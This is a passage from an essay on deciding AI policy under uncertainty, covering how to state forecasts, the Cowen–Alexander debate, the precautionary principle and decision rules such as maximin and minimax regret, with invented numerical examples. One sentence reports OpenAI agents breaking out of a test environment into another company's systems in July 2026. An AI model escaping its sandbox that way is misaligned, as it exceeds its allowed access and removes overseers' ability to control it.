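A median also hides both the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. Suppose the experts' central dates for some event have a standard deviation of 10 years, and so does each expert's own forecast. The total standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years. Someone who looked only at the spread of the central dates would understate the total by nearly a third.

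### Rules for stating a forecast

A forecaster can prevent most of these misunderstandings in a few sentences. Suppose an economist wants to say how likely AI is to cause a large fall in call-centre employment by the end of 2030. The numbers in her forecast are invented for illustration.

- **State the definition.** She chooses a fall of at least 20 per cent from the 2026 level, in the official count of call-centre workers. "AI causes a large fall" would leave people arguing in 2030 about what is large and what caused it, so she forecasts the fall itself and discusses AI's share separately.
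- **State the condition, and how likely it is.** The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives dates that apply only if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. The economist puts the chance of a fall at 40 per cent if there is no new law limiting AI in call centres and 15 per cent if there is one. She thinks such a law has a 20 per cent chance, so her overall figure is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15, or 35 per cent.
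- **Give a range and say what it covers.** Other reasonable assumptions would move her figure to anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent. She says that this is a range of probabilities, not a range for the size of the fall, and adds that she has good evidence about what the software can do but little about how customers will react.
- **Say how much rests on a model.** Her 40 per cent combines a trend model, which gives 60 per cent, with her own judgement, which gives 20 per cent, in equal parts. A reader who distrusts the model can then put more weight on the 20. The AI Futures Project's forecasters likewise assign weights to three methods of estimating when AI will automate coding.
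- **Reserve some weight for the unforeseen.** If she lists three ways in which employment might fall, she adds "something else" and gives it a share. If 3 of her last 20 forecasts came true or failed for a reason that she had not listed, 15 per cent is a sensible start.
- **Log every change with its date and reason.** Suppose she raises her 35 per cent to 45 in June. If she writes down that 4 points came from new employment figures and 6 from correcting her model, readers will not mistake the whole change for news about AI.

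## Whether ignorance is a reason to go ahead or to hold back

Even with a carefully stated forecast, a government may know only that the chance of a disaster is between 1 and 50 per cent. Some people think that developers should carry on because nobody knows what AI will do, while others think they should stop for the same reason.

### Cowen's argument for going ahead

In March 2023 the American economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog for going ahead. The Free Press reprinted the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). His argument has six steps:

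1. Most living Americans have known only a world that the United States dominated and in which no technology changed society radically. AI is ending the long calm in technology, and American dominance may not last either.
2. Nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw where they would lead, and nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term results of AI.
3. Every specific future is therefore unlikely, including one in which AI destroys humanity.
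4. The old stability is ending whatever people decide about AI, so nobody can choose to keep it.
5. Stopping would give up large benefits, including help against other threats to humanity, and might leave China to build advanced AI first. Countries would not agree to stop together.
6. Americans should therefore "take the plunge".

Cowen expects AI to cause great upheaval and does not claim it is safe. He has funded research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He also gives a reason to distrust pessimism. It is easier to picture everything being destroyed than to picture how a changed society would hold together, so people who reason about AI from scratch become gloomier the longer they go on.

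His claim that nobody can predict conflicts with his expectation that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is itself a long-term forecast. The philosopher Justin Weinberg, in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, adds that calling AI's effects as unpredictable as those of fire or the printing press is a bold prediction. The historical examples are also weaker evidence than they look, because if a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be alive to cite it.

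### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), argues that Cowen's case comes down to a bad inference, that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would not be a reason to stop worrying.

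He then looks for a better version of the argument and suggests that Cowen may mean that things which kill all of humanity are very rare. But there is no agreed reference class for AI more capable than people, or for alien starships.

Perhaps he means that extinction is only one possibility among many. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or traders who want uranium, or they could have died long ago. But listing 100 possibilities, with the aliens killing everyone in one of them, does not make the danger 1 per cent, because adding another 100 harmless possibilities would halve that figure.

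Or perhaps Cowen thinks people should ignore a danger until someone has proved it is real. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people and treated that as a reason for calm, even though nobody had yet studied the question.

Cowen is right that any detailed future is unlikely, but an outcome that many futures share can still be likely. If AI kills everyone in 300 of 1,000 equally likely futures, the risk of extinction is 30 per cent, and if it does so in two, the risk is 0.2 per cent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* that most outcomes are bad once the intelligence that matters is no longer human, so a critic can reject most details of any scenario without removing the danger. Uncertainty about the future neither supports nor weakens that claim, but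 evidence about the goals that capable systems acquire could do either.

Radical uncertainty about AI's safety should not help the pessimists either. A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply noted that it should move both optimists and pessimists toward the middle. Alexander put the risk of extinction at 33 per cent and said he had reached that figure by thinking hard. He complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33 per cent, 1 per cent or no particular number.

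### What the reply leaves standing

On the most charitable reading, Cowen is comparing two dangerous courses, going ahead with AI and stopping, rather than inferring that AI is safe. He thinks stopping is worse because rivals would continue and the benefits would be lost. None of the versions of the argument that Alexander rejects includes these claims about stopping.

Whether stopping is safer than going ahead depends partly on how likely a rival is to build the same AI systems anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going ahead carries a 5 per cent risk of a catastrophe from AI. If America stops, there is a 70 per cent chance that a less careful rival builds the same systems, with a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe. Stopping also adds 1 percentage point of risk from other disasters, such as a pandemic that AI could have helped to prevent. The total risk after stopping is 0.7 × 6 + 1,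 or 5.2 per cent, so going ahead is slightly safer. If an agreement reduced the chance of the rival building the systems to 20 per cent, the total would be 2.2 per cent, and stopping would be much safer.

The size of the danger also matters. If the two risks from AI were 10 and 12 per cent, and the rival were still as likely as before to continue, stopping would be safer than going ahead, with a total risk of 9.4 per cent. Alexander's reply therefore does not refute Cowen's comparison, but the comparison requires at least a rough estimate of the danger, which Cowen declines to give.

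The answer also depends on whether countries could agree to slow down. Cowen ruled this out in 2023, noting that governments could not even make the United Nations work. Kokotajlo has since proposed an agreement between the United States and China, verified by inspectors. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would prohibit very rapid progress through automated AI research and delay superintelligence until around 2040. The proposal is not evidence that either government would sign it. Trials of inspection methods would be more informative, since they could show whether a country could cheat. Several developers supported Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026, but supporting a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

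Even a country competing with rivals over AI may not do best by going as fast as possible. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the value of AI to a country depends on what remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. To use invented figures, a country that gains $100 billion from AI and loses $40 billion to such incidents does worse than one that gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion.

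Some of the disagreement is about values. Cowen counts AI's potential to prolong American dominance as a benefit, but a reader in Brazil or India could accept all his predictions and still give this no weight.

### The precautionary principle

The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from an ignorance about AI much like the one Cowen describes: nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control or survive it. Yet its title advises caution. In environmental law, such advice is usually called the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms.

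Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes examples of a weak and a strong form of the principle. The weak example is the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, officials and campaigners issued the stronger Wingspread Declaration in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's supporters. As the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains, the strong form is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

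Applied to AI, the weak form of the precautionary principle rules out only the excuse that nobody has proved the danger. It doesn't specify which measures to take, so a government could satisfy it by paying for a few more safety tests.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. In an invented example, a hospital's doctors miss 200 cancers a year. An AI tool would reduce that to 120 but would also lead to 30 needless operations. Using the tool threatens patients' health, and so does refusing it, since 80 more cancers would be missed. Applied consistently, the strong form would forbid both.

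Sunstein offers psychological reasons why people still find the principle useful. They feel losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is harmless, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and overlook the side effects of regulation. At the hospital, people would see the needless operations as harm done by a machine but the missed cancers as ordinary bad luck. These habits may explain why the principle is popular, but neither they nor Cowen's remark that destruction is easy to picture shows that caution is wrong in any particular case.

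In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends the strong form of the principle as a rule about who has to show that a product is safe. It requires firms to research the risks themselves. This makes sense for AI in one respect, because developers hold much of the evidence and can withhold it, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

It is hard to decide how much proof of safety to demand. By the same calculation as for forecasts of rare events, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a serious accident to show that one happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. A developer may be able to run that many trials of a hospital tool, but not of the arrival of the first system that can do all AI research, which happens only once. Demanding statistical proof for such a system therefore amounts to banning it, which has its own risks.

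### Harm that nobody can undo

One way to rescue the precautionary principle is to shift the burden of proof only for harm that is ruinous or irreversible. People can compensate victims and change the rules after an ordinary accident, but not after ruin. A small risk of ruin also becomes a large one if people keep taking it. If a technology has a 1 per cent chance of destroying a society each year, it has about a 40 per cent chance of doing so within 50 years.

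The table applies this test to four decisions about AI. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Decision | Lasting harm it might cause | What people could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights of a powerful model | Attackers keep the model for good | Defences against its misuse |
| Build systems much more capable than people | Permanent loss of control, or extinction | Nothing, if the worst happens |
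| Pause for two years in one country | A rival gains a lasting lead | The pause, but perhaps not the lead |
| Ban advanced AI everywhere | A disaster that AI could have prevented, or lasting power for those who enforce the ban | The ban, if its enforcers allow it |

Both going ahead and holding back could therefore cause irreversible harm. The risks are not equal, because a government can lift a pause but nobody can reverse extinction. Even so, a temporary pause could do permanent harm if a rival used a two-year lead to dominate the world for good. When both courses could be ruinous, people can't use the restricted principle to choose between them and have to compare how likely and how bad each outcome would be.

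They also need to agree on how plausible a threat must be before it counts. In "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful system acts against people's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. More observations would do much less to settle the risk of nuclear war, which depends largely on chance.

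A risk can be large enough to matter even if it may turn out to be zero. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI poses no risk of catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance that it poses a 20 per cent risk. The overall risk is 2 per cent. That is as high as a well-established risk of 2 per cent, but research could change the estimate to 0 or 20 per cent, which is a reason to do the research and may be a reason to wait for the results.

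Some early evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo sees the attack as a sign of worse to come. It shows that developers can temporarily lose control of their systems, but it is much weaker evidence that they could lose control permanently.

### What a state may restrict

Cowen also objects to precaution on political grounds. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he says that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state in response to an uncertain risk.

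Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They consider estimates of the risk of extinction from AI too poorly supported to pass this test, so the state should not use them to justify restrictions such as requiring a licence to develop models. Funding research on defences needs less justification, because it does not restrict anyone's freedom.

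*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions, while the Wingspread Declaration puts it on those who want to go ahead. Either rule determines what to do while evidence is missing, so the choice of rule can matter more than the evidence.

Putting the whole burden on one side faces a serious objection. Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights. Some experts think this has a 1 in 100 chance of helping terrorists cause a pandemic, and others think the chance is 1 in a million. If the state forbids publication, it restricts the company, and if it allows publication, the company exposes everyone else to a danger. Either way, the people affected can reasonably reject the belief behind the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle favours the company only if a restriction by the state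 needs more justification than a risk that some citizens impose on others. Better evidence could narrow the gap between the experts, but it could not settle whether restrictions do need more justification, because that is a question of value.

Narayanan and Kapoor also take a side in their own recommendations. They want governments to encourage competition and open models cautiously, and to be ready to change course. They accept that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they favor it partly because limiting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

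But they do support better early warning, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of AI incidents and more technical expertise in government, because these would help whatever AI turns out to be like. A reader of their earlier essay said governments should check that a policy is good enough if the risk is high, as well as worth having if the risk is negligible.

### Planning for the worst

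In the *Foreign Affairs* article *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) of RAND seem to take the opposite position. They recall how the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the plans of successive American presidents. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly had not planned for the most difficult consequences. Chorev and Predd expect AI to bring even greater disruption, perhaps within this decade. They accept that nobody can know exactly how it will develop, and argue that leaders should be ready to adapt whether or not they expect much from AI.

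These examples are all disasters that happened. A fair test would also count the disasters that governments prepared for but that never came, and what the preparations cost.

Preparing for an event is also different from restricting people to prevent it. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a crisis game about AI and biology, proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, more intelligence work, and playbooks for officials. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which followed an exercise with the Canadian government, urges governments to start assessing and addressing the most challenging scenarios immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor could support much of this.

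The conflict begins with measures that work only if they are in place before the emergency. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, for example. Suppose an AI cyberattack would do $100 billion of damage (all figures here are invented). An emergency plan costs $50 million a year and would reduce the damage by a tenth, or $10 billion, so it is worth its cost if the chance of an attack is at least 0.5 per cent a year. A licensing system costs the economy $20 billion a year and would prevent half the damage, so it is worth its cost only if the chance is at least 40 per cent a year. People who disagree widely about the danger can therefore still agree on the plan, but only those who think an attack is very likely would find licensing worthwhile. Larger possible losses would make licensing easier to justify, which is why estimates of the risk of extinction have so much influence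 on the debate.

"Assume the worst" also leaves open which outcome is worst. A government that most fears losing control of AI will want a few closely supervised developers, while one that most fears terrorism or the abuse of concentrated power may want many developers and widely available defences. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between these approaches is unlikely to work, because protection against one danger can increase the other. Even maximin, the formal rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires judging which outcomes to consider and how bad they are. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to take both kinds of danger into account. They argue that people need to retain meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, which is possible only if rival powers keep the world stable enough.

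Evidence could settle part of the dispute between planners and critics of restriction. The case for limiting publication would be weaker if tests showed that hospitals, banks and power companies could withstand attacks by the most capable open models, and stronger if those institutions failed even with good warning and well-rehearsed plans. How much freedom to give up for a given reduction in danger would still depend on people's values.

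### The same ignorance in two decisions

Ignorance alone does not favour going ahead or holding back. Suppose a library is considering a chatbot to answer readers' questions and knows only that the chance of failure is between 1 and 30 per cent. The chatbot would save $100,000 if it works and cost $10,000 if it fails. Even with a 30 per cent chance of failure, the library can expect to gain $67,000, and it can switch the chatbot off at any time.

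A power company wants AI to run its whole grid without human operators. This would save $1 billion if it works and cost $50 billion if it fails. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent, the company can expect to gain about $0.5 billion, but if it is 30 per cent, the company can expect to lose more than $14 billion. Two equally ignorant organisations can therefore reach different decisions because they differ in what they could lose and whether they could recover it. The power company may also have a better option than adopting or rejecting the whole plan, such as letting AI run one district for a year while engineers stand ready to take over.

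## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are missing

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who know what could happen but not how likely each outcome is. The rules often lead to different choices from the same facts. Suppose a government is considering three policies for advanced AI. It could let developers carry on as they are. It could let them continue but build resilience, for example by strengthening cyber defences and keeping manual backups for power and payments. Or it could halt work on more capable systems. The table shows invented payoffs in points, which combine all the benefits and harms of each policy relative to halting.

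| Policy | Slow change | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 50 | 100 | −100 |
| Build resilience | 40 | 80 | −30 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Four rules that need no estimate of probability

Under maximin, the government looks only at the worst outcome of each policy and chooses the least bad. The worst outcomes are −100, −30 and 0, so it halts.

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares policies by their regret. A policy's regret in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the policy's own payoff. Under slow change, for example, the best payoff is 50 and halting has a payoff of 0, so its regret is 50.

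| Policy | Slow change | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Build resilience | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Halt | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The government chooses the policy with the smallest figure in the last column, so it builds resilience.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces it to short notes he published in 1951. The government gives a weight *a*, from 0 to 1, to the best outcome of each policy and the remaining weight to the worst:

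- Carry on: 100a − 100(1 − a) = 200a − 100
- Build resilience: 80a − 30(1 − a) = 110a − 30
- Halt: 0

It halts if *a* is below about 0.27, builds resilience if *a* is between 0.27 and 0.78, and carries on if *a* is higher.

The fourth rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every future as equally likely. Carrying on then averages 16.7 points, building resilience 30 and halting 0, so the government builds resilience.

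Each of the three policies therefore ranks first under at least one rule. Looking at what each rule leaves out helps in choosing between the rules.

Maximin ignores potential gains. If resilience were worth 8,000 points in the fast and safe future and scored only 1 point less than halting in the dangerous one, a government using maximin would still halt. Schwarz gives a more extreme example in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*. Two people find a plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters on it in green ink, in which case the other must pay a penny. Someone following maximin would refuse the offer because they might lose the penny.

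Hurwicz's rule takes gains into account but leaves out every outcome between the best and the worst. If carrying on lost 90 points under slow change instead of gaining 50, the result would be the same. The weight *a* is also hard to justify to anyone else. It isn't a probability, so no evidence about AI could show that 0.8 is too high.

Equal weights apply the principle of indifference, so the choice depends on how the official divides up the futures. Suppose the official splits the dangerous future into an accident, a cyberattack, a pandemic, a war and a coup, each with the dangerous future's payoffs. There are now seven futures, and the average for resilience falls to −4.3, so the government halts. If the official instead splits the fast and safe future into four, carrying on averages 58.3 and resilience 55, so the government carries on.

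### When a threshold is enough

Schwarz thinks all rules for choosing without probabilities are terrible, and doubts that anyone ever needs one. He thinks people can always assign probabilities, even if only vague ones. A vague probability may be enough, because a government doesn't always need to know exactly how likely a danger is.

Let q be the probability of the fast and dangerous future, and suppose the other two futures share the remaining probability equally. The expected value of each policy, its probability-weighted average payoff, is:

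- Carry on: 75(1 − q) − 100q = 75 − 175q
- Build resilience: 60(1 − q) − 30q = 60 − 90q
- Halt: 0

Carrying on and resilience are equally good when 15 = 85q, which makes q about 18 per cent. Resilience and halting are equally good when q is about 67 per cent.

| Probability of danger | Carry on | Build resilience | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.25 | 55.5 | 0 |
| 15% | 48.75 | 46.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 40 | 42 | 0 |
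| 50% | −12.5 | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | −47.5 | −3 | 0 |

An adviser who puts the danger at 25 per cent and one who puts it at 60 should both recommend resilience. Advisers who put it at 15 and 20 per cent should recommend different policies, but a mistake would make little difference because the policies differ by only about 2 points at either figure. The government should therefore focus on finding out whether q is well below or well above 18 per cent.

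The thresholds also depend a little on the assumption that the two safe futures are equally likely. If change is certain to be slow when the dangerous future doesn't happen, the government should switch to resilience when the probability of danger reaches 12.5 per cent and to halting at 57 per cent. If change is certain to be fast instead, the thresholds are 22 and 73 per cent. An adviser who puts the danger at 30 per cent can therefore recommend resilience without any view about how fast AI will improve.

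The size of the loss matters far more. Suppose the losses in the dangerous future were ten times as large, at 1,000 points under carrying on and 300 under resilience. The thresholds would then fall to about 2 and 17 per cent, and the adviser who puts the probability at 30 per cent should recommend halting. Thresholds can make an exact probability unnecessary, but only for people who roughly agree about how bad the outcomes are.

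Water engineers use the same idea. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs by Brown and colleagues. They started with a target, a 95 per cent chance of fully meeting demand for water in any given year, rather than a detailed climate forecast. They then worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would cause the existing reservoirs to miss it. Climate scientists only had to judge how likely the region was to become too dry, which is much easier than giving a probability for every possible climate.

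Helgeson points out that this simplification has drawbacks. "Too dry" covers both a slight shortage and a severe one, so it is harder to say how bad missing the target would be. The dividing line may also be wrong for policies other than the one the engineers started from. The government's table has the first problem too, since its "fast and dangerous" column gives a single payoff for everything from a serious accident to a permanent loss of control.

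### When the probability is a range

Suppose the government's advisers can only say that q is between 5 and 50 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a range to a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities. Here, members who put q below 18 per cent prefer to carry on, and the rest prefer resilience. Nobody prefers to halt, because resilience has a higher expected value than halting at every probability in the range.

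The government can therefore drop halting without settling on a number. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, discuss three rules for sets of probabilities, and all of them would exclude it:

- Under maximality, the government rejects a policy if a single rival is better at every probability in the range. This leaves carrying on and resilience.
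- Under E-admissibility, it rejects a policy unless that policy is best, or equal best, at some probability in the range. Here this also leaves carrying on and resilience.
- Under Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), it compares the lowest expected value of each policy. These are −12.5 for carrying on, 15 for resilience and 0 for halting, so it builds resilience.

The first two rules can leave more than one policy to choose from. Some philosophers object that this leads to paralysis, because a person may be unable to compare the remaining options. According to the encyclopedia, however, one reason for using ranges is to show when the evidence is insufficient to rank two options. A government must still choose, and it could do so on other grounds, such as which policy is easiest to reverse, or by using the third rule.

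Γ-maximin is less pessimistic than ordinary maximin because it gives the dangerous future no more weight than the evidence allows. But only the top of the probability range affects the result here. Lowering the bottom from 5 per cent to zero would change nothing, while raising the top from 50 to 70 per cent would make the government halt. One alarmed adviser could raise the top that far, so the government needs to ask what evidence supports the highest figure.

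### Adding an option that changes the ranking

Suppose a developer proposes a fourth policy called sprint, in which the government subsidises AI and removes most safety rules. It would be worth 60 points under slow change, 200 in the fast and safe future and −300 in the dangerous one. The payoffs of the other policies stay the same, but their regrets change because sprint raises the best available payoff in two of the futures.

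| Policy | Slow change | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Build resilience | 20 | 120 | 30 | 120 |
| Halt | 60 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Sprint | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Adding Sprint changes the government's choice under minimax regret from resilience to carrying on, even though Sprint ranks last under minimax regret, maximin and equal weights. A developer that wanted the government to carry on could therefore get its way by proposing a more reckless option that the government would never accept.

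Sprint is a defensible choice for some people. It has the highest expected value if q is below about 21 per cent, and Hurwicz's rule selects it if the weight on the best outcome is above 0.69. But the switch to carrying on is now even harder to defend, because when the two safe futures are equally likely, sprint is better than carrying on if q is below about 22 per cent, and resilience is better than carrying on if q is above about 18 per cent. Carrying on is now the only one of the four policies that is not best at any value of q.

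With the new option included, two of the rules for ranges give different results. When q is between 5 and 50 per cent, maximality permits carrying on, because no single rival does better across the whole range. E-admissibility rules it out, because at every value of q in the range at least one rival does better. A government that compares policies only in pairs can therefore keep one that no adviser would recommend, whatever their estimate of q in that range.

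It may sometimes be reasonable for a new option to affect a choice between old ones. Schwarz mentions the economist Amartya Sen's argument that a polite guest might take a slice of cake if another remains, but leave the last one. A new option can also provide information. If the developer's proposal shows that rivals abroad can sprint, the government should revise its payoffs and probabilities. Neither reason applies if the government learns nothing new from the proposal.

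Other rules have different faults. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can meet five conditions that all look reasonable. His proof uses options like these:

| Option | Future 1 | Future 2a | Future 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. At first there are only two futures and two options. A pays 2 in future 1 and 1 in future 2, while B pays 1 and then 2. Without probabilities, neither future counts for more, so A and B are equally good.
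2. Someone splits future 2 into 2a and 2b, which have the same payoffs for A and B, and then adds option C. Neither change should affect how A compares with B.
3. C pays the same amounts as B with futures 1 and 2b swapped, so B and C are equally good.
4. A must then be exactly as good as C. But C pays as much as A in two of the futures and more in the third, so C ought to be better.

Anyone who chooses without probabilities has to give up one of the conditions. Equal weights violate the condition about splitting futures. Maximin violates the last condition, that one option is better than another if it is never worse and sometimes better. For example, a government that halted advanced AI but exempted safe medical tools might gain 10 points more than with a complete halt in the two safe futures and lose nothing in the dangerous one. Maximin ranks the two policies equally because both have a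 worst outcome of 0.

The usual objection to giving every future equal weight is that the result depends on how people divide the futures. Gustafsson concludes that this objection applies to every plausible rival too. He considers counting two futures as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably create an enormous number of futures. Schwarz objects that this approach could also lead people to ignore evidence. Someone who has seen 1,000 black ravens would have to bet that the next will not be black, because there are more ways for a raven to be another colour than to be black.

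Schwarz accepts that the proof doesn't show every rule is terrible, and philosophers have contested several of its conditions. The practical lesson for the government is to redo the calculation with futures split or merged and with extreme options removed. Resilience has the highest expected value whenever q is between 21 and 67 per cent, whether or not sprint is in the table.

### Futures missing from the table

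Every rule so far assumes that somebody has already listed the policies, the futures and the payoffs. If the government had overlooked the dangerous future, carrying on would be best in both remaining futures, so every rule would select it. Omitting a future can also make caution look safer than it is. Suppose that in a fourth future a careless rival takes the lead if the government halts, and the payoffs are 20 for carrying on, 10 for resilience and −120 for halting. Halting would then have the lowest worst-case payoff of the three original policies, and a government using maximin would build resilience.

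In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson call this problem limited awareness. One of their examples is Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. Importing coal seemed workable too, and the people who chose hydropower did not know that it affects the climate less, which was one of the best reasons to choose it. Unforeseen consequences can therefore count in favour of an option as well as against it.

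People who don't suspect that they have overlooked anything cannot allow for it. But Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn to recognise situations in which surprises are likely, such as complex decisions and the introduction of radically new technology. In these cases they suggest adding a column headed "??" for possibilities that the decision-maker cannot yet describe. She gives this column a probability and a rough value for each option, based on how similar decisions have turned out.

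Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a plan to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might think the plan better than doing nothing in every future she can describe, yet reject it because she expects its unforeseen effects to be bad enough to outweigh this advantage. Her choice is consistent with maximising expected value, since the calculation includes the unforeseen effects.

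The same method can change the government's decision. If the government gives danger a 10 per cent chance among the futures it has listed, carrying on is worth 57.5 points and resilience 51, a lead of 6.5. If it then gives "??" a 10 per cent chance, the other columns keep 90 per cent of the weight and the lead falls to 5.85. Resilience is now the better choice if, in the unforeseen futures, it does on average at least 58.5 points better than carrying on (5.85 divided by 0.1). It does 70 points better in the dangerous future, so the government should build resilience if unforeseen futures would on average be about as damaging as the dangers already listed. If the government gives "??" only a 5 per cent chance, resilience has to do about 124 points better in those futures.

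When choosing between policies, a government can ignore surprises that would affect them all equally, just as someone choosing a pension can ignore a meteorite that would kill everyone. It should consider whether one policy would leave people more exposed to a surprise than another would.

Some economists and philosophers doubt that anyone can value the unknown in this way. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the philosopher Laurie Paul thinks people can judge only the value of discovery itself, and the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø suggest that a value for "??" reflects how much someone likes surprises. Steele and Stefánsson reply that people can also draw on past experience. For AI, however, the relevant past includes both bad and good surprises. Early industrialists did not foresee that they would change the climate, and most people who heard about the first computer networks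 in the late 1960s did not foresee pocket computers with access to most human knowledge. One official could reasonably give the extra column a positive value and another a negative one.

Steele and Stefánsson also propose that people defer to their better-informed future selves. Suppose a minister expects that once she learns what she has overlooked, she will be equally likely to put the danger at 5 or 35 per cent. Her estimate now should be the average, 20 per cent, which is just enough to favour resilience in the original table. Likewise, if she expects to prefer resilience once she knows more, she should prefer it now. This applies only if greater awareness is the only change she expects. She has no reason to defer to a future self whose judgement has got worse or whose basic values have changed.

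This proposal makes her views consistent, but it doesn't help her discover what is missing. For that, Steele and Stefánsson point to scenario planning, in which people identify the main factors that affect the outcome and combine their extreme values. The government's table uses two factors, speed and danger, which give four combinations, but it has only three columns. It leaves out slow and dangerous change, such as modest AI systems that gradually weaken banks or elections.

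### When each rule is defensible

Maximin makes most sense when the worst outcome would be ruinous, nobody can say how likely it is, and avoiding it means giving up little. Keeping hospital staff able to run ventilators by hand might meet these conditions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein says that regulators may be tempted to eliminate the worst case when they cannot assign probabilities, and that AI may pose problems of this kind. Halting AI is harder to defend on these grounds because it gives up large gains, possibly including treatments that patients are waiting for.

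Minimax regret suits people who will later have to explain why they did not choose something else, provided that the list of options is fixed and interested parties cannot add to it. Hurwicz's rule is easier to defend for someone investing her own savings than for a minister, because the weight it gives to the best and worst outcomes reflects the chooser's temperament, and other people would bear the minister's losses. Equal weights can serve as a first calculation if the evidence is equally weak for every future and dividing the futures differently gives the same answer.

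Expected value is most convincing for decisions that people make many times, such as whether to use a chatbot to sort letters, because gains and losses average out. A government can't rely on later gains to make up for a catastrophe. The legal scholar Daniel Farber warns that ignoring or playing down possible catastrophes, such as runaway AI, can seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis. When nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, it is more honest to report the threshold probability at which the decision would change than to give a single estimate. If the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, Γ-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. This is a reasonable way to protect people who would suffer the loss without having chosen the risk.

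Whoever chooses the rule may not bear the losses if it goes wrong. Suppose an AI company would receive all the gains in the original table but bear only a tenth of the losses, so that it loses 10 points in the dangerous future if it carries on and 3 if it builds resilience. If the company maximises its own expected value, it should carry on until the probability of danger reaches about 68 per cent, while the threshold for society as a whole is 18 per cent. The thresholds can differ this much even when the company and society agree about the evidence and use the same rule.

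A law that made the company pay for all the damage would lower its threshold to 18 per cent, but only if the company could pay. If its assets were worth 10 points, it could lose no more than 10 under either policy, so it would not gain by building resilience, however likely the danger was.

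## Testing policies against many possible futures

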